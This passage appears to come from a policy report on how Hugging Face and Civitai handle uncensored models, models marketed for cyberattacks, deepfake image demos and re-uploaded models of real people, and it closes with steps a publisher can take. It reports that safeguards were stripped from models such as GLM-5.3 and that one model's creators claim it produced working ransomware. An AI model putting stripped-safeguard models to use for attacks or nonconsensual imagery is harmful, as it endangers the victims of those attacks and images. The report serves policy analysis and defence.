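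Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face has not visibly changed any of this. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and suggested that Nvidia could help improve its safety, but announced no new content rules. The copy of the content policy archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* on 21 October, seven weeks after the announcement, was still dated 10 April 2025. The sale still needs regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

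### Models marketed for cyberattacks

On 11 November 2026, the news site Transformer published an investigation into how Hugging Face applies its ban on attack tools. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. That is fewer than 10a Labs found, probably in part because some uploaders don't use those tags.

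In early October, Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another uncensored version from the same uploader stayed online behind an access gate, as did other people's models that were also advertised for attacks. One model's creators claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first version.

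Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a breach of Hugging Face's policy. This seems too strict, since a model that no longer refuses requests may have no particular skill at hacking and may have been made for writing fiction. Models advertised for cyberattacks are a clearer case. A legitimate security tester might want one, but the policy's ban on content designed for unauthorised access appears to cover at least those advertised for ransomware.

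These models are also more capable than the uncensored models of a few years ago. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

### Deepfake tools

Hugging Face also runs many of the demos on its site, so it has more control over them than over downloaded weights. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, combines three pieces of evidence on how easily people could use these demos to make sexual images of others without their consent.

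Bouchaud and Semenzin first collected up to 100 of the most popular demos for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these contained a check on what the demo produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. A safeguard inside the image model would not show up in that code, so they also asked nine models behind leading image-editing demos to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

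Researchers put up image-editing demos that recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests, and an AI model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a child. About 95% of the people targeted were women.

Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised their demos for sexual use. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. A few persistent users could have raised the share considerably by rewording a request each time it failed. But even a much lower share would be a good reason to filter such demos. An EU ban on AI systems designed to make these images, or lacking reasonable safeguards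 against them, was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

A ban by another platform, Civitai, is a good test of how well removal by a single site works. Civitai hosts image models, and in May 2025 it announced that it would remove all models made to depict real people. Payment companies had pressured it because users were making sexual images of women without their consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

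Civitai had given uploaders some warning, and its users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, often under meaningless names. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find these copies, but the users had also built an outside index that led to them.

A week later, Transformer found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, including one with the likeness of a teenage actress. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of the models after receiving a list of links, but left others online and did not ban the main uploaders. The company asked people to report such content.

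Civitai's ban still had some effect, because only about a tenth of the deleted models were known to be on Hugging Face, and casual visitors were less likely to come across them there. But anyone who knew about the index could get the copied models as easily as before.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without waiting for reports. The Zurich researchers' list included a hash for each deleted model, and the company could have searched for files that matched, much as LAION searched for abuse images. Hash matching finds only exact copies, because compressing or merging a model changes its hash. Platforms would still need to respond to reports and act against accounts that keep re-uploading banned models.

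### Whether to host uncensored models

Some people have legitimate reasons to use a model that does not refuse. Security testers need to write exploits, and some can't get into the vetted programmes run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Novelists write about violence, and researchers who study how refusals work need to compare models with and without them. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

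GitHub similarly allows people to publish exploits and malware for security research because it considers this a net benefit to defenders, though it may restrict access to stop an attack in progress.

The main argument against hosting these models is that it makes them available to many more people. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but said that offering the finished models to everyone is different. 10a Labs' finding that applications multiplied as models became easier to use supports his point. Its estimate that the 3,471 originals came from only about 1,055 publishers does too, since it means a small number of people do the technical work and anyone can use the result.

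Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". But a platform can restrict some uncensored models more than others. A small uncensored model that writes violent fiction adds little to what is already available, so a tag or a gate is enough. If the base model can exploit real software flaws, an uncensored copy is much more dangerous, and the platform has good reason to restrict it regardless of how the uploader describes it.

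The uploader's description is useful evidence of purpose. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed when it enforces its ban on AI tools for making child abuse images, extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. Hugging Face could apply the same test to models advertised for attacks. Uploaders might respond with blander names, as the people who copied Civitai's models did, but attackers would then have more trouble finding the models.

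### What a publisher can still do

Once other people have copies, the publisher controls only its own page and any demo it runs. That page is still worth keeping up to date, since new users and people making copies often start there. Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports about their models. Most other steps a publisher can take are voluntary.

If someone finds a fault, the publisher should correct the model card first, because this takes minutes and fixing the model may take weeks. The correction should go at the top of the card, with the date and the affected versions. If the university in the example learns that its model gives adult doses for children, it should say so on the card even if it doesn't yet know why.

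A fixed version needs a new version number and new safety tests, since the repair can cause other faults. The publisher should not quietly replace the old file under the same name. Researchers reproducing a published result would get different answers without knowing why, and users of a compressed copy could not tell which version it came from. The model card should state that copies made before a certain date still have the fault.

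Some faults, such as revealing private details from the training data, are serious enough to justify withdrawing the model before a fix exists. Withdrawal is most effective early, when few people have copied the model. The publisher should leave a page explaining what happened, because someone who finds only a dead link will probably look for a copy elsewhere, and that copy may come with no warning. The publisher can still share the faulty version on request with researchers who need it to check a published finding, if the risk allows.

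The publisher should then notify the people who already have the model. If the download was gated, the publisher has their email addresses. Otherwise, it can find models that list the released model as their parent and post a notice on each one's page, though this will miss copies that don't list it. It can also ask the accounts that made compressed copies to replace them. One request to an account that converts thousands of models may reach more users than a notice on the original page. The notice should not direct readers to the harmful material, a difficulty LAION faced when it cleaned LAION-5B.

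If a copy breaks the licence or the platform's rules, the publisher can report it to the host. The report should include the exact link, because in the Civitai case Hugging Face acted on a list of links but left similar models from the same accounts online.

Publishers need a way to receive reports of problems. The public discussion tab works for ordinary errors, but a report that describes a working attack or quotes somebody's medical history should go to a private address. A doctoral student who trained the model may leave the university within a year or two, so the model card should give a group address that others will keep reading.
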